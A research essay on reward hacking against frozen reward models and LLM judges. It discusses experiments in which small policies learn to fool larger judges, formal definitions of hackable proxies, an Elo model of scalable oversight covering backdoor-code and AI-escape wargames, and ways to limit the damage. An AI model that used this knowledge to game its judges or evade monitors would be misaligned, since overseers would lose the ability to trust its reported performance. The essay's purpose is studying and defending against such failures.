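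Another difference is that the Go adversary began with random weights, whereas a language model can already write plausible answers before this training begins. Developers often use a KL penalty to keep the model near that starting point, which makes rare exploits harder to find but gives little protection against common ones. In Wang's experiments, which had no such penalty, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge after moving only 5 to 7 nats from its starting point, about as far as choosing the best of 1,000 responses moves a policy. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy needed 13 to 16 nats to reach the same fraction against the 7-billion-parameter judge.

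Theory offers a rough idea of how much movement a fixed reward model can justify. Aouad and colleagues prove that in their simplified model, the gain in true score cannot exceed

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the second term is 7.6 nats, and moving further cannot raise the limit. Developers can't use this figure directly as a training limit, because reinforcement learning also spends nats on changes that affect neither score.

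### How accurate a proxy has to be

If a perfect judge is safe, the next question is how close to perfect a judge has to be. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Writing J for a policy's average reward, this means that there are policies π and π′ with

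J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. It may still treat two policies as equal when one is better.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot always cleans a definite set of rooms, a proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen can create ties but cannot reverse a ranking. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen.

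Even the safe proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing else, while another cleans the kitchen every day. The proxy gives them 0.5 and 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, among all randomized policies, an unhackable proxy must rank policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so adjusting the probabilities can expose any other difference in ranking. The problem remains even among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

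Language models normally sample their outputs, so this standard is extremely demanding. Even a judge that ranks every individual response correctly can be hackable. Suppose three responses have true scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the judge gives them 0, 0.6 and 1. A policy that always gives the middle response gets 0.6 from the judge and has a true score of 0.5. A policy that gives the best response 55% of the time and the worst one otherwise averages 0.55 on both. The judge scores the first policy higher, although the second is better.

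Yet a policy that fully maximized this judge's score would always give the best response, which is the right result. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. Their theorem shows that developers can almost never rule out hacking based on the quality of a learned reward alone. They recommend limiting either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimization. They also prove that any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike has an unhackable proxy that differs from the true ranking but still distinguishes some policies. Choosing among a few finished models can therefore be safe with an imperfect score, but developers can't tell from this result whether their own score qualifies.

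*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a weaker definition of reward hacking, which compares the optimized policy with the one developers started from. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs only if optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward from where it started. By this test, the judge of the three responses is safe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same test and proves that maximizing its repaired proxy cannot produce a policy worse than the reference policy.

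The two definitions classify some of the experiments differently. Gao and colleagues' policies began to overoptimize once their gold scores passed the peak, but under the weaker definition they weren't hacking until those scores fell below their starting level. Zhou's policy barely qualifies, because its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point while the judge's pass rate climbed. Wang's smaller policy, whose accuracy fell from 33% to 2% under the weakest judge, counts as hacking under both definitions. Developers who watch only for a loss of accuracy could miss that their judge has become much easier to fool.

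### The Elo model of oversight

These definitions leave out how capable the policy and the overseer are. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between a Guard, which does the overseeing, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. Each language model gets a separate Elo rating for each role. If the ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard wins with probability

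p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini wins half the time. One rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

Engels and colleagues then relate these ratings to general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena rating. Below some level of ability, a model can't play the game and its rating in that role is flat. Above that level, the rating rises linearly with ability until further ability no longer helps. The slope shows how much general ability helps in that role. Engels and colleagues fitted this relationship in four games, using up to 14 models with Arena ratings between 1103 and 1377.

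| Game | Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one hidden killer | Helps both sides, Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side after three rounds | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a hidden fault in a program | Helps both sides, Houdinis more | 10.0% |
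| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI escaping in a role-played scenario | Helps the monitor, hardly the AI | 9.4% |

The debate result is close to the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In Backdoor Code, stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, but the reviewer was no less likely to notice the working ones.

The percentages assume that developers use the best number of oversight steps. In nested oversight, a trusted Guard oversees a somewhat stronger model, which then becomes the Guard for an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, the target is 400 points more able, and ratings in both roles rise point for point with ability. A single step succeeds half the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With three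 equal steps, the overall success rate falls to 56%. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, one step is best. Replacing a fixed overseer with a series of stronger ones therefore helps only in games that favour the overseer.

The model leaves out training pressure. Engels and colleagues prompted the Houdinis to deceive but did not train them against any particular Guard. They say training would be more realistic, but that they could not fine-tune many of the models because they were proprietary. The ratings measure performance in something closer to a first encounter than to thousands of rounds of practice against the same judge.

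Wang's results show how much practice can matter. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge initially rejected 73.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers, but only 14% late in training. If each rejection counts as a win for the Guard, the judge went from a lead of about 177 Elo points to a deficit of about 315. The policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25% over the same training, so greater general ability cannot explain the roughly 490-point swing.

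The results in Go also don't fit a single scale of general ability. The cyclic adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo, which would put it about 600 Elo points above KataGo, but it lost to amateurs whom KataGo beats easily. A more realistic model would let a Houdini's rating depend on how long it has trained against a particular Guard. Engels and colleagues suggest testing their framework on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which would be one way to measure that effect.

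### Six predictions

If a frozen overseer resembles a frozen opponent in the relevant ways, the evidence from games leads to six predictions about overseers. The table rates how well the evidence from overseers supports each prediction.

| Prediction | Status | Main exception or gap |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy score outruns the true score | Supported | Some training runs never find an exploit |
| The exploiting policy need not be stronger than the judge | Supported | The policies tested were small |
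| Exploits transfer between similar judges | Mixed | Transfer does not closely follow model family |
| Patching known exploits is cheap and does not stop new ones | Mixed | Nobody has compared the costs for judges |
| A stronger fixed judge reduces the damage without ending it | Supported | Size is a poor guide across model families |
| An overseer that changes needs variety as well as movement | Untested | No experiment separates the two |

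Proxy scores have risen more than true scores with frozen reward models, with frozen judges, and with the people who checked answers in Wen and colleagues' study. But two of Zhou's five Gemma runs showed no inflation, and neither did the main run with Agnihotri and Kapoor's calibrated judge.

A policy doesn't have to be stronger than its judge to fool it. Wang's smaller policy fooled judges with up to 16 times as many parameters, and one of Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policies fooled gpt-oss-120b. Greater ability may still help. Wang cites experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more, sometimes after a sudden change in behaviour.

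The evidence on transfer looks different when Wang's fooled fraction is applied to Zhou's results. The wrong answers that Zhou's policy learned to give used up 60% of the remaining room for false positives in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 46% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 65% in Gemma, and 17% in Llama. Of the two judges unrelated to the policy, Gemma was fooled about as thoroughly as the closely related Qwen judges, and Llama much less. These figures come from a single training run.

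Wang also showed a small Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. The answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly affected Llama, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. The answers that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges produced fractions between 0.07 and 0.36, although some of those that fooled the largest judge were correct, and the grading program had misread them. Fooling a better judge may require an error that is more convincing to everyone, but Wang didn't test this explanation.

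The Go experiments provide good evidence that patches take few resources to make but are incomplete. For language models, the evidence is partial. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found short strings that flip judges' verdicts, and a judge hardened against them no longer showed sudden rises in false positives during training. Kirchner and colleagues' retrained verifiers also resisted for longer, but a new sneaky prover eventually beat them in every round. A full test would repeat what Tseng and colleagues did with KataGo. Researchers would repair a frozen judge, record the resources used, and then train a new policy against it with a comparable budget.

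Within the same model family, larger reward models and judges slowed or reduced the damage in most comparisons. Wang also cites a study by Raychev and colleagues (2025) in which the reward model's size mattered most, even when the reward model was already far larger than the policy. This protection can take a lot of computing power. Liu and colleagues used four eight-processor machines to train each policy and another four to run the reasoning judge.

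The need for variety is the least certain prediction. Tseng and colleagues' defended Go program kept beating earlier attackers because its training data still included games from every round. But all nine attackers came from one line of training and used some form of ring, and Tseng and colleagues name this lack of diversity as a main weakness of the defence. Wolf and colleagues' updates to their reward models helped even without the older comparisons, and keeping those comparisons increased both the variety and the amount of data. To separate these two effects, researchers could update one judge on outputs from several independently trained policies and another on the same number of outputs from a single policy.

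### When a fixed overseer is enough

A fixed overseer is enough when its score covers everything developers care about. Answer keys, proof checkers and thorough program tests can meet this standard for some tasks. The programs that learned to pass two simple tests showed that a partial check is not enough.

A fixed judge can also be enough if it can solve the problem and commits to its own answer before seeing the policy's. Zhou tested this again with a Gemma policy and a Qwen3 judge. The judge accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers from two runs that had gone badly when it was shown them, but at most 1% when it had to solve the problems without seeing those answers. Using the second procedure as the reward prevented inflation in all three runs. This works as long as developers don't need the policy to become more capable than the judge.

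Sometimes there is little for a policy to exploit. Zhou proposes a risk score that developers can calculate before training:

risk = (the judge's initial false-positive rate) × (1 − the policy's accuracy).

In Zhou's main experiment, the risk score was 0.651 × 0.791, or about 0.51. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the policy already answered correctly 89% of the time, training produced no inflation. In a separate test using Wang's data on eight judge-policy pairs, the risk score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the eventual fooled fraction, compared with 0.76 for the judge's AUC. Eight pairs are too few to show that the risk score is the better predictor, and it ranks settings by risk without identifying a safe level.

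In other cases, developers can use an imperfect overseer for a limited amount of training and stop before the true score falls. To find that point, they need correct labels only for a sample of answers kept out of training, but the sample has to be large enough to detect that fall. At 60% accuracy, 200 labelled answers give a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a slow decline could go unnoticed for some time. With 1,000 answers, the standard error is about 1.5 points.

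Labeling the sample is hardest for the tasks where developers most want an AI judge. Kenton and colleagues list summarizing long documents or records of a coding agent's work, open-ended research, and weighing values against each other. Experts would have to do the labeling, and finding errors that the policy has learned to hide would take them longer than the three minutes per question that Wen and colleagues' readers had.
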